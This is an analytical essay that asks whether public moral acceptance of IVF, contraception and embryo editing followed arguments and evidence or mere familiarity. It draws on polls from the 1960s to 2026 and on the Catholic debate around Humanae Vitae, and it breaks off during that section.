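# Does moral acceptance of new technologies follow reasons or familiarity?

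## What it would mean for acceptance to follow reasons

Moral acceptance of a technology is the judgment that using it is permissible. People condemned contraception, artificial insemination and in vitro fertilization (IVF, in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body) as immoral when they were new, but most people in Western countries later accepted them. Writers disagree about why. People may have changed their minds because of arguments and what they learned about the consequences, or they may simply have got used to the technologies.

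In 2010 the science journalist Ronald Bailey gave the pattern a catchy name in the title of his article *From Yuck to Yippee!*, published in the American libertarian magazine Reason. People first feel revulsion at a new technology, then enthusiasm. Bailey's longest example is contraception. An American law of 1873 made it a crime to sell contraceptives, and in 1915 a New York court jailed William Sanger, who had given an agent his wife Margaret's pamphlet on birth control and then refused to pay the fine. Fifty years later, with the birth control pill on the market, the political scientist Andrew Hacker predicted that people would take it for granted within two decades. Artificial insemination followed a similar course. In 1958 the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted lawmakers to make the use of donor sperm a crime. In a later Reason article, *If People Could Genetically Modify Their Children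 to Be Smarter, Would They?*, Bailey extended the sequence to four stages: revulsion, fascination, acceptance and finally mandates.

In his 1923 lecture *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that biological inventions tend to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual". One of his examples was milk. Drinking a cow's secretions ought to strike a newcomer as indecent, yet people who grew up with it find it natural, and Haldane's contemporaries felt a slight disgust at the idea of milking cows by electricity. He thought prejudice sustained the ritual once it was established, so he evidently did not believe that reasons had led people to accept it.

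Bailey expects the public to embrace cloning and the genetic enhancement of children as well, once they are safe and effective. The technology has moved closer to that point. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) reports that Columbia University scientists found a precise way to edit human embryos without the chromosomal damage that earlier methods caused. How much trust Bailey's forecast deserves depends on why the public changed its mind about earlier technologies, and his account in Reason suggests two explanations. He credits the turn on IVF to the birth of a healthy baby, which is evidence. But he also applauds Hacker's line about taking the pill for granted, which sounds like habit.

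Other writers have favoured one explanation or the other. The science writer Robin Marantz Henig, whom Ridley quotes with approval in *Remember how vilifed were the IVF pioneers*, thinks the public accepts a new technology easily once someone has shown it to be safe. An article on the same history in The Conversation describes Americans getting "used to the idea" of doctors manipulating embryos. The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, also thought habit played a part, and he deplored it. He wrote that films, cartoons and jokes had made people more accepting of human cloning. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though "not always for the better". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2009), replied that people did well to lose a very long list of repugnances, including those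 toward vaccination, dissection and interracial marriage. Both men could be right about their examples, but whether a change in attitude was good or bad doesn't show whether reasons or familiarity caused it.

### Accepting, liking, using and permitting

Moral acceptance is easy to confuse with liking a practice, using it, or allowing it by law. Caplan feels faint at the sight of a syringe but takes the injection because he thinks it is the right thing to do, so he accepts a practice he dislikes. People may also use a technology they do not accept. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Bailey quotes in Reason, looked at a poll in which most Americans rejected changing a baby's genes to raise its intelligence. He guessed that the result would not matter at all, because parents would want the procedure if it were safe. Some of those parents might still think it wrong. The law can also allow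 a practice without endorsing it morally. When US regulators approved the pill in 1960, an official of the Food and Drug Administration explained that the decision rested on safety and that the agency had no choice about the morality. Similarly, many people think adultery is wrong but would not want the police involved.

Bailey's article does not separate these. It cites a 1969 poll on whether test-tube babies were against God's will alongside a 1978 poll on whether people approved of IVF and would consider using it, then adds bills in Congress and a much later question about whether the pill is good for society. Each is informative, but they do not form a single series, and only some measure moral acceptance.

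The fact that people accept a technology also leaves open whether they are right to accept it. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, distinguish changes in social morality, meaning what people believe and do, from changes in what is actually good or right, and pass no judgment on the latter. The distinction matters because a population can respond sensibly to the best evidence of its day and still be mistaken, or come to the correct view through habit.

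### Seven explanations of a rise in approval

In this report, a change of verdict is *reason-tracking* if it happened because of relevant arguments or evidence and would not have happened had they pointed the other way. Both conditions are needed. Suppose a woman opposed IVF in 1977 and approves of it in 1985, having heard in the meantime that the children are healthy. If she would have come to approve even after hearing that many were ill, the good news played no part in her change, even if it was a sound reason for it. Now suppose a public pays no attention to results and merely gets used to IVF. Its verdict would also have been different if the first babies had been ill, since the clinics would presumably have closed and nobody would have got used to IVF. But its change of verdict is not reason-tracking, because nobody changed their mind on account of the children's health.

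Two of the seven explanations, *argument* and *evidence about consequences*, track reasons when they work properly. Argument can change people's minds without any new facts. For example, someone who objects to IVF as unnatural but accepts caesarean sections might drop the objection after hearing that it would rule out caesareans too. Evidence about consequences is new information about how a technology affects people. In *Understanding value change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022) suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can be justified in revising in light of new information or experience. New technologies create many opportunities for such revision because many of their social effects become clear only after years of use.

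*Habituation* is the weakening of a first reaction through repeated contact alone, without new information. A medical student who felt sick at her first dissection and feels calm at her twentieth may have learned nothing about the ethics of dissection. In the related *mere exposure effect*, repeated contact makes people like a stimulus more, but the stimulus is neutral to begin with, not repellent. Outside the laboratory, contact and information tend to come together. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* objects that news coverage of embryo editing risks making the technique look safer than the evidence supports, and that it helps to normalize the technique. A reader of such coverage gets a claim about safety and more exposure to the technique at the same time.

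People with a *status quo bias* favour a state of affairs because it is the present one. People with the related *existence bias* treat the fact that something exists or is common as evidence that it is good. Neither bias requires long familiarity with the thing being judged. Someone could oppose a proposed clinic and then defend it the week after it opened, without ever having been inside.

*Conformity* is a shift towards what one believes other people think. Van de Poel, drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, distinguishes what people believe to be good from what they believe others consider good. The two can differ so much that everyone in a group follows a norm that each member privately rejects, which is called pluralistic ignorance. When the members learn one another's real opinions, many more of them may say they approve of what the norm forbids, even though hardly anyone has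 changed their mind about it.

*Cohort replacement* can shift average opinion without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, observed that discussions of public opinion often assume that people have changed their opinions, when the makeup of the public may have changed instead. Cohort replacement is an incomplete explanation on its own. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, a paper from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American adults), splits it into two processes: a growing share of people born after some date, and whatever caused them to differ lastingly from their elders. Any of the other explanations could supply that cause by acting on the young.

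Finally, there may be a *change in what people take the question to mean*. Danaher and Sætra discuss the example of mechanical ventilators, which let hospitals keep a body going after the brain had stopped working. This raised the question of whether doctors may do so to preserve organs for donation, and it led to a new definition of death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster and Rueda, 2025) uses "brain death" to show how moral concepts develop alongside a technology and then shape its moral effects. Someone asked in 1955 whether a surgeon may remove a beating heart from a patient would have understood this as killing, while someone who has the concept of brain death may understand it as organ donation after death. The two could give opposite answers even if they agreed about the ethics of killing and of donation.

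### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when approval rises, which uses of a technology gain approval, what happens after bad news, and whose views change.

| Explanation | Timing | Selectivity | Response to bad news | Who changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | When the argument spreads, possibly before anyone has used the technology | Only the uses that the argument covers | Small, unless the news refutes a factual premise of the argument | People of any age who met the argument and found it convincing |
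| Evidence about consequences | After results come in | Uses with a good record | Approval falls, further for worse news | People who learn the results, above all those who had feared harm |
| Habituation | Gradually, with contact, whether or not results are in | Whatever people meet often, and things that resemble it | Small, as long as contact continues | People with the most contact, including those who know nothing of the results |
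| Status quo bias | Soon after the practice becomes the existing arrangement | Uses already in place, not proposed extensions | Small, while the practice stays in place | Anyone who now sees it as the normal state of things, former opponents included |
| Conformity | After people learn, or come to believe, that others approve | Uses that their own group approves | Depends on how the group reacts | People whose friends, church or party have moved |
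| Cohort replacement | Over decades, at the pace of births and deaths | Uses that the young grew up accepting | Small among adults whose views have set | No individual; the membership of the public changes |
| Changed meaning of the question | When the wording, or the example people picture, shifts | Uses that people now picture when asked | Approval falls if the news revives the older picture | People whose answers change while their view of any fully described case stays the same |

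These are tendencies, and a defender of any row could stretch it to fit other findings. A broad argument from personal liberty covers every use of a technology, so people who approve of every use may still be following an argument. Selective approval is stronger evidence that people are following reasons when they have encountered none of the uses. Suppose they approve of editing an embryo to remove a heart defect and disapprove of editing it to raise intelligence, at a time when no clinic offers either. Habituation could explain the difference only indirectly, through the resemblance of the heart repair to ordinary medicine. Bad news about a technology would be the best test, but researchers can't control when it arrives, and a scandal that closes clinics also ends the contact on which habituation depends.

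### Why one rising line fits all of them

Most of what we know about public morality comes from polls in which a new sample of people answers the same question every few years. Such polls can settle little. Suppose, for example, that 40% of adults approve of a technology in one year and 70% approve thirty years later.

Polls could show the same rise in approval, from 40 people in 100 to 70, in several ways. Perhaps 30 doubters read the medical results and changed their minds. Perhaps the same 30 read nothing and stopped feeling uneasy, or noticed that their friends had stopped. Approval could also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 of the original 100 died, of whom 10 had approved, and 50 young adults took their places, of whom 40 approve. Together with the 30 approvers among the survivors, that makes 70. Or 30 people may have heard "an experiment on a child" in the first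 poll and "a routine treatment" in the last, without changing their view of either.

Breaking the samples down by year of birth helps show whether approval rose because younger generations replaced older ones. If each generation's approval stays flat while younger generations start higher, replacement explains the rise. If approval climbs within generations, living people have probably changed their answers, but the breakdown does not show which of the other six explanations accounts for the change.

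More than one explanation can be true at once. In the same imaginary country, turnover might account for 20 of the 30 points and changed minds for the other 10, with some of those people persuaded by the safety record and others merely used to the technology. Two processes can also affect one person, as when familiarity weakens a reaction that had kept her from listening to an argument. Danaher and Sætra identify six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs, from adding options to shifting the balance of power in relationships, and describe how these combine and interact. Van de Poel warns against assuming that a mechanism found in one case also operates in the next, or that it is the only one operating there. The useful question about IVF or the pill is therefore how much of the change followed reasons, and the share may well differ between them.

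If acceptance follows reasons, anyone who forecasts moral views, whether a person or an AI system, has to predict how the technology will turn out, whereas if it follows familiarity, they mostly have to predict how often people will encounter it. The answer also affects how much weight the forecast should carry today, because a view that people would reach by learning more deserves some consideration now, while one they would reach through repeated exposure may not.

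## Opinion polls and surveys on in vitro fertilization, 1969 to 2026

Commentators who expect the public to eventually accept cloning or gene-edited babies often cite IVF as the precedent. They usually rely on two American polls. In 1969, a Harris poll found that a majority thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth in England of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, Gallup found 60% in favour. Reason magazine compares the two results and concludes that revulsion "swiftly gave way to approval".

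But the two polls measured different opinions. People may believe that IVF is against God's will without condemning the couples who use it, or object to it themselves while believing that God does not. The Catholic Church had called the procedure "illicit", yet 56% of the Catholics in Gallup's 1978 sample favoured it.

People were also judging a different thing in 1969. There were no IVF babies yet, and the British researchers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe had reported only early development in a dish. Soon afterwards, according to a University of Cambridge web page on magazine science, the cover of Life magazine showed a fetus in a Petri dish, with its umbilical cord and placenta, next to a photograph of a mother and baby. Anyone with that picture in mind would have been judging babies grown in dishes. In August 1978, Gallup's interviewers explained that the embryo had gone into the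 mother's uterus and grown there. Some of the apparent change in opinion may therefore be a change in what people took the question to mean. To find out how much, we would need a poll from before the first IVF birth that used the August wording.

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification, denies that public opinion on IVF turned around. It describes the public's first reaction to Brown's birth as "fascination and approval" and accuses commentators of rewriting history so they can say people will get used to designer babies too. The Center is right about August 1978, when a clear majority approved of IVF although it was far too new to be routine. But the debate began well before Brown was born. During the 1970s the US government stopped funding IVF research and Congress considered banning it, and we can't learn from a poll taken after the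 birth what the public thought then. By August people had also seen a healthy baby, which was some evidence that the procedure could work but not much evidence that it was safe.

### What Americans approved of in August 1978

Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* describes a Gallup telephone poll of 2,684 adults, conducted from 4 to 7 August 1978. In the poll, 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it (27% in Gallup's original report) and 53% said they would be willing to use it if they could not otherwise have a child. The full wording of the questions is in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). The board was advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) on whether to fund IVF research.

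Gallup included a reason in each answer. Interviewers said that some people opposed the operation because they felt it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise couldn't. They then asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. Neither answer fitted someone worried about birth defects or discarded embryos. The question also set a rather abstract objection against a very sympathetic benefit, so the 60% partly reflects how people weighed those two considerations.

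A second survey from the same few days suggests that the wording mattered. Harris telephoned 1,501 American women for Parents magazine and found that 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. In Gallup's sample, 61% of women were in favour. Sampling error could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

Harris also asked what the approval covered:

| Should the procedure be available to ... | Women answering yes, August 1978 |
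|---|---|
| married couples otherwise unable to have children | 85% |
| single women unable to have children | 22% |
| unmarried couples living together and unable to have children | 21% |
| single women who can have children | 12% |
| lesbians or homosexuals | 11% |

Although only 52% of the women approved of the procedure, 85% wanted married couples to have access to it, so at least a third supported access without saying they approved. A poll that asked only one of these questions would have found either near-consensus or a narrow majority, depending on which it asked.

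When asked about timing, 63% of the women said they would prohibit the procedure until further testing showed its effect on birth defects, while 24% wanted it available at once. This is the most direct sign in any of the early polls that opinion depended on evidence, because the majority said in advance that the results mattered, although people who say they will wait for results do not always look at them.

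Gallup's figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Of those who could explain IVF correctly, 75% favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not. Gallup concluded that understanding was a key to people's attitudes. Schooling explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. People who had been to college were three times as likely to explain IVF correctly as those with only a grade school education, and far more likely to approve of it (74% against 30%). But if people with the same schooling had approved at the same rate whether or not they could explain IVF, the gap would have been under 10 points instead of 22, based on Gallup's breakdowns. We can't tell whether understanding led to approval, or whether people who liked the idea read more about it.

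### The objections on offer

Judging whether people followed arguments requires knowing which arguments were available. The ethicist LeRoy Walters listed twelve issues for the Ethics Advisory Board, in order of how often they came up in the ethical literature. Risk to the future child came first and the moral status of the early embryo second. Risk to the woman who supplied the egg came eighth, and the naturalness of the method ninth.

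Among the women who disapproved, 47% told Harris that the procedure was unnatural, 30% gave moral or religious reasons, and others mentioned the dangers. Evidence that the children were healthy could rebut the objection that ethicists discussed most, but not lay opponents' most common objection, that the procedure was unnatural. If those opponents later dropped their objection because the children were healthy, they were responding to something other than the reason they had given.

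Only about 11% of the women surveyed both disapproved of in vitro fertilization and called it unnatural, and twice as many were unsure. Good results could have won over many people who had never firmly objected.

Walters found two camps in the debate over embryos. The Catholic writers Andre Hellegers and Richard McCormick pointed out that about 200 embryos had been transferred to women and lost before Brown's birth, and argued that when in doubt about the value of such early life, we should protect it. Edwards replied that many people already accepted the loss of early embryos, since contraceptive coils almost certainly expel them. Walters thought better technique might narrow the disagreement. He suggested that if doctors fertilized one egg at a time and froze the rest, much of the problem of discarded embryos would go away.

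### The United States from 1978 to 2026

Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, three months after Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it morally wrong. They were still divided over destroying frozen embryos created by IVF, which 49% considered morally acceptable and 43% morally wrong.

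Gallup first included IVF in its list of moral questions in 2024, so the 82% has no directly comparable earlier figure. A loose comparison with the 60% of 1978 suggests a substantial rise. In 1978, 71% of adults under 30 favoured IVF but only 47% of those aged 50 and over, and by 2024 nearly all of the older group had died. If the whole public in 2024 had approved at the same rate as the under-30s in 1978, the figure would have been 71%, an increase of 11 points, or half of the rise. Later generations may have started out more favourable still, or people may have changed their minds. We can't separate these explanations without the same question at both dates.

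Support also rose unevenly. In 1978, 51% of people who had been to church in the past week favoured IVF, compared with 65% of those who had not. In 2024, 63% of weekly churchgoers found it acceptable, compared with 91% of those who seldom or never went. Even allowing for the different questions, the gap seems to have widened. Familiarity alone would not obviously explain this, because churchgoers have had as many years as anyone else to get used to IVF. A standing moral argument against it, repeated by people they trust, might explain it, and so might the wish to agree with fellow members of the congregation.

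Opinion on discarding embryos has hardly changed since 1978, when Harris asked whether doctors should be allowed to fertilize several eggs, implant one and discard the others. Women favoured this by 45% to 40%, while Catholics opposed it by 48% to 39%. The split in 2024 was similar, at 49% to 43%, though the 2024 question was about morality and the 1978 question was about permission.

Approval rose on the question of whether IVF harms children but did not change on whether an embryo has a right to life. This is what we would expect if evidence about consequences had driven the change, because the millions of healthy children born through IVF are evidence only on the first question. Habituation predicts much the same pattern, since people meet IVF children at school and at work but almost nobody meets a discarded embryo. To tell the explanations apart, we would need people who have a lot of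 contact with embryo disposal, such as laboratory staff, but they chose the job and may have been more accepting of it from the start.

Many Americans seem to have no settled view about embryos. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that a quarter of adults favoured a ban on destroying embryos created during IVF, about a third opposed one, and 4 in 10 did neither. This indifference did not show up in answers to Gallup's question. In the AP-NORC poll, about 6 in 10 favoured protecting access to IVF, well below the share who find it morally acceptable, perhaps because people can approve of a practice without wanting a law about it.

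Gallup's May 2026 survey of 20 behaviours did not include IVF, but its results, reported in *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, show that approval can fall. The share of Americans who found birth control acceptable fell from 90% in 2024 to 83%. Approval of cloning animals fell to a record low of 27%, although Gallup had been asking about it for 25 years and people had plenty of time to get used to the idea.

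### Fourteen Australian polls

Australia, unlike the United States, has a long series of polls with the same wording. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003) compiled 14 national polls from July 1981 to November 2001, each with about 1,000 respondents, in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Interviewers asked each time whether people approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for married couples who can't have children. Approval rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

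Approval did not rise steadily between those figures. It fell by 8% in the year after the first poll, and Kovacs and colleagues suggest that bad publicity about matters such as discarded embryos may have been the cause. They describe a steady increase after that, but their pooled figure for the polls from July 1982 to January 1997 is 74.8%, which is lower than in the first poll. The pooled figure for 2000 and 2001 is 85.6%. So for a decade and a half, while IVF was becoming an ordinary part of Australian medicine, approval was on average no higher than when IVF was new. This does not fit well with a simple account in which approval grows with familiarity. Perhaps national pride raised approval in the first poll, since Australian doctors had just produced some of the world's first IVF pregnancies.

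If the publicity caused the dip, people were responding to bad news, which habituation alone would not make them do. But this is a single dip, and the publicity is only a suggested cause. None of the published questions was about why people disapproved.

The pollsters added other questions as new uses became controversial:

| Use | Approval when first asked | Approval when last asked |
|---|---|---|
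| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Surrogacy | 32% (1982, payment not mentioned) | 30% if commercial, 53% if altruistic (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |

In a surrogacy arrangement, a woman carries a child for someone else. Australians judged commercial and altruistic surrogacy very differently, though the two are medically the same and people had known about both for equally long. In 1982, when interviewers did not mention payment, 44% disapproved of surrogacy. In 1993, 59% disapproved of the commercial kind and 36% of the altruistic kind. The undecided seem to have made up their minds in opposite directions once the question mentioned payment. Familiarity with surrogacy as a technique can't explain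 the gap between the two kinds. Something about payment must have mattered to people, whether it was an argument about exploitation or only a dislike of mixing babies and money. Selective approval is evidence that people are drawing a distinction, but not that they have a good reason for it.

Approval of embryo donation rose by 20 points between 1982 and 1993, but disapproval was 30% in both years. The net change came entirely from the undecided, who fell from 25% to 5%.

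Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women more than quadrupled in Australia between 1993 and 2000. Donor insemination was already decades old and changed little in that time, so the rise probably had little to do with the technology. Most likely, Australians had become more accepting of lesbians as parents. Surveys elsewhere show the same shift. In 1978, only 11% of American women would have let lesbians or homosexuals use IVF, half as many as would have let infertile single women use it. Fauser, Boivin and colleagues (2019), in *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, surveyed 6,110 people in six European countries and found slightly more support for access for female couples (64%) than for single women (61%). Much of the apparent growth in acceptance of reproductive technology may therefore reflect growing acceptance of the people who use it.

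### Europe in 2026

By 2026 pollsters in Europe had moved on from asking whether IVF is acceptable. The Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey, conducted that February, of 8,688 people aged 16 to 75 in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. The survey opens by asking whether the state should pay for fertility treatment. Majorities in all four countries thought it should, from 54% in the Netherlands to 64% in Italy. The trust is a British charity that campaigns for more reproductive choice, but its questions were fairly plain.

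In Britain and the Netherlands, where surrogacy is legal, an average of 68% thought it should be, compared with 43% in Spain and Italy, where it is not. This might be status quo bias, but countries where people dislike surrogacy are also more likely to ban it, because legislators respond to voters. The results on genome editing suggest that people don't simply follow the law. None of the four countries allows doctors to establish a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so people there can't have got used to clinics offering the treatment. Yet majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported its use to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition.

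Choosing a child's sex had much less support. Majorities in every country except Spain opposed allowing it for personal preference. The Progress Educational Trust asked the British public the same question in 2022 and got very similar answers. Four years is a short time, but sex selection was not a new idea in 2022, as the bioethicist Willard Gaylin was already worried about it in 1972.

The trust suggests that generational divides in several of its results may mean views will shift with time. That depends on young people keeping their opinions as they age. In Britain, 65% of those aged 16 to 24 wanted state-funded treatment, compared with only 46% of those aged 65 to 75, but young people may need the treatment themselves. In Spain, support was lower among the youngest (56%) than among the oldest (67%).

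### Comparing people with more and less contact

We cannot tell from national trends whether the people who came to approve of IVF were those who had encountered it most often or those who had learned most about it. Some researchers have tried to find out by comparing individuals.

Fortin and Abele (2015), in *Increased Length of Awareness of Assisted Reproductive Technologies Fosters Positive Attitudes*, tested whether familiarity increases approval. They asked 287 American women in an online panel how long they had known about infertility treatments, and had them rate six statements on a nine-point scale, for example that the benefits outweigh the risks or that the treatments tamper with nature. Women who had known about the treatments for longer were more favourable, as Fortin and Abele had predicted from the mere exposure effect.

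The relationship was weak. The coefficient of 0.188 means length of awareness accounted for about 3.5% of the differences in attitude. The result also depends heavily on the only 30 women who had known about the treatments for a year or less. More importantly, length of awareness is a poor measure of repeated contact. A woman who has known about IVF for ten years has also had ten years of news about how the children turned out, and the study can't separate the effect of that news from the effect of contact. She may also have learned of IVF early because she was already interested in it. Knowing someone who had been through treatment, which is a better measure of contact, made no significant difference to the women's general attitudes, but it was associated with lower confidence in how the treatments are regulated.

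In *Contact, moral foundations or knowledge*, Malina, Roczniewska and Pooley (2021) directly compared how contact, moral values and knowledge relate to acceptance of women undergoing IVF. They asked 817 people from the student pool of a Polish university whether they knew anyone who had undergone IVF. Participants also took a 62-question test on the subject and filled in a standard questionnaire about how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity matter to them morally. The researchers then measured how willing participants were to have a woman undergoing IVF as a neighbour, a friend or a son's wife.

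Contact explained 0.4% of the differences in willingness, and the moral considerations explained another 14.5%. People who cared most about preventing harm were more accepting, while those who cared most about sanctity were less accepting. Knowledge added 3.7%. This probably understates its role, because the researchers entered knowledge last and credited any overlap to the other two factors. Alone, the knowledge test scores would account for about 10%.

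These results count against the idea that personal contact wins people over, but they should be read cautiously. Nearly everyone was willing, with an average score of 4.75 out of 5, so there was little variation to explain. When Malina and colleagues instead sorted people into accepting and unaccepting, allowing for morals and knowledge, those who knew an IVF patient had nearly twice the odds of being accepting. They also did not measure moral acceptance directly, since someone can be glad to have a neighbour whose treatment they think is wrong. Another problem is the knowledge test, which the researchers wrote with the help of a fertility clinic and an association for parents undergoing IVF. One item states that IVF children do not have developmental disorders more often than others, and a person might get that wrong because they distrust IVF.

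People can also get used to IVF without knowing anyone who has had it. Every participant in the study had grown up in a country that was arguing about IVF in public, and a comparison between individuals will miss any effect of familiarity that reaches everybody. Across Poland, approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 60% in 2008 to 79% in 2012. Births and deaths can't explain much of that rise in only four years, so many Poles must have changed their answers.

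Students who take part for course credit and members of online panels are not typical of a country. Shreffler, Johnson and Scheuble, in *Ethical problems with infertility treatments*, had better samples, from representative telephone surveys of 930 adults in one Midwestern state and 580 women aged 25 to 50 in the wider region. They examined both social position and exposure to infertility treatments, and found that age and education best predicted ethical views, so exposure was again not the main influence. People had more serious concerns about techniques that might produce a child biologically unrelated to the woman or her partner, a distinction that does not correspond to how familiar each technique is.

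All of these researchers questioned people only once, so they could show that approval and knowledge go together but not which came first. Someone who favours IVF has more reason to read about it. Following the same people for several years would help, and so would giving information about IVF to a randomly chosen group of them.

Knowing more about fertility treatment does not always make people view it more favorably, either. Fauser and colleagues describe an earlier international study of 10,045 people who were trying to conceive, in which those who knew more about fertility held more negative beliefs about treatment, especially its physical and emotional effects. About 70% of the sample had been through treatment, often without success, so they had learned about it from experience. They objected that treatment is gruelling, which is compatible with thinking it morally acceptable.

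The general public has a more favourable view of how well IVF works. Respondents in the six-country survey estimated its success rate at 47% on average, when the real figure was 25% to 35% per cycle. Most of the women in Fortin and Abele's study were favourable to infertility treatment, but only 17% of those tested knew that malformations are more common among the children it produces. They may have known the more important fact that the great majority of these children are healthy. But if people have based their approval on the evidence, their understanding of it has been rough and rather optimistic.

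## Catholics and contraception before and after Humanae Vitae

In the early 1960s most American Catholics seemed to accept their Church's ban on contraception, but by the end of 1968 most rejected it. The order of events is clearer here than for IVF, because demographers recorded whether Catholic wives used contraception and pollsters asked Catholics what they thought of it. In July 1968 Pope Paul VI repeated the case against contraception to a public that largely hoped he would drop it.

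### The case against contraception

Until 1930 the Christian churches broadly agreed to condemn contraception. That year the Anglican bishops cautiously approved it for some married couples, and Pope Pius XI replied that contraception was a grave sin. Russell Shaw, a former spokesman for the American bishops and a defender of the teaching, tells this history in Angelus News (2018).

The best-known statement of the argument came later, in *Humanae Vitae* (Paul VI, 1968), an encyclical, or letter setting out papal teaching. Sex in marriage unites husband and wife, and it also makes them capable of having children. Paul VI held that God joined these two meanings and that people may not separate them, so each act must keep its relation to procreation. A couple may still have sex when the wife happens to be infertile. If they have serious reasons to avoid a child, they may deliberately limit sex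 to her infertile days, a practice then known as rhythm. But they may not do anything to make a fertile act infertile.

Paul VI granted that a couple using rhythm and a couple using condoms both want to avoid pregnancy. But he argued that the first couple use a faculty nature has given them, while the second obstruct a natural process. The dispute is over whether that difference matters morally. Good results could not settle it, because Paul VI thought contraception was wrong whatever its results.

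Paul VI did predict that contraception would encourage infidelity, that governments might impose it, and that a man who grew "accustomed" to it might stop respecting his wife. So he also worried about habituation, but about its effect on how husbands regarded their wives rather than on how people judged contraception.

### The commission

Pope John XXIII set up a small commission on population and birth control in 1963, and Paul VI expanded it to more than seventy people, including three married couples. The contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who had helped test it, argued that it was a variant of the rhythm method and therefore permissible.

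Most of the commission came to favour a broader change. In their final report, *Pontifical Commission on Birth Control*, Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues (1966) argued that the morality of sex in marriage depends on whether the marriage as a whole is generous towards children, not on whether each act could produce one. They thought the tradition had condemned a selfish refusal to have children, which is different from spacing births for the good of a family. They also pointed out that the Church had already accepted the rhythm method, which deliberately separates sex from reproduction. They still ruled out abortion and, in general, sterilization.

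The minority of theologians on the Papal Commission who opposed any change admitted that if they had "clear and cogent" arguments from reason alone, the commission would not have needed to exist. They relied instead on the claim that the Church could not have been wrong for centuries about something it had told people their salvation depended on. They also denied that the teaching was a product of its times. They rejected the suggestion that churchmen had banned contraception because society needed more births, replying that Augustine and Aquinas had thought the earth sufficiently populated already.

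The National Catholic Reporter, an American weekly, published the secret documents in April 1967. People have called them the majority and minority reports ever since. The ethicist Germain Grisez, who worked with the conservative side, objected in an account on the website Catholic Bridge that the two texts were not counterparts.

Paul VI set aside the majority's conclusions. He explained that the commission had not fully agreed and that some of its proposals departed from what the Church had always taught. He still believed that his contemporaries were well able to see that the teaching was reasonable.

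### What Catholics did and what they thought

Westoff and Bumpass (1973), in *The revolution in birth control practices of U.S. Roman Catholics*, found that the share of married Catholic women using methods the Church forbade rose from 30% in 1955, before the pill was on sale, to 51% in 1965, three years before the encyclical, and to 68% in 1970.

Catholics' beliefs at the time are harder to establish. In 1963 the priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley cited studies showing overwhelming support for the ban and wrote that Catholics accepted it "with a vengeance". If use rose steadily between 1955 and 1965, nearly half of Catholic wives were already using forbidden methods by then. Many of them must have been either breaking a rule they thought was right or telling researchers what they thought a Catholic ought to say.

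In 1965 a Harris poll found that 52% of American Catholics thought the Church should allow birth control devices, 15% wanted to keep the ban and 33% were unsure. These figures come from *A Half Century of Defiance* in *Conscience*, the magazine of Catholics for Choice, which campaigns against the ban. The same year Gallup found that two-thirds of Catholics knew their Church opposed birth control. Of these, 61% expected the Church to approve it eventually, and more than half of that group expected approval within five years. PBS's *The Pope Issues Humanae Vitae* presents the 61% as a share of all Catholics, but the correct share is about 40%.

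A month after the encyclical, Gallup found that 28% of American Catholics favoured the pope's position, according to PBS. That is nearly twice the share who had wanted to keep the ban in 1965. Paul VI may have won over some of the undecided, although the two polls asked different questions. Eight in 10 Catholics in their twenties disagreed with him.

The use of forbidden methods rose by about 2 percentage points a year between 1955 and 1965 and by more than 3 points a year between 1965 and 1970. We can't tell from these surveys how much of the later rise came after July 1968, but the encyclical did not reverse the trend.

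The most recent polls show broad acceptance of contraception, even among devout Catholics. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports that 84% of Catholics want the Church to allow birth control, including 72% of those who attend Mass weekly and 90% of the rest. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) covers views on morality rather than Church rules. It reports that 13% of Catholics said using contraceptives is morally wrong, 41% said it is morally acceptable and 45% said it is not a moral issue.

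### Did couples weigh the arguments against their experience?

Patrick and Patty Crowley, who founded a Catholic organization called the Christian Family Movement, were one of the married couples on the commission. They surveyed their members about the rhythm method, and Patty Crowley read some of the replies aloud in an address. A theology blog later printed the address in *Women Speak About Natural Family Planning* (2012). One mother of seven wrote that her husband travelled for work and kept arriving home at the wrong time of the month. Another said she stiffened at a kiss on the cheek for fear of raising her husband's hopes.

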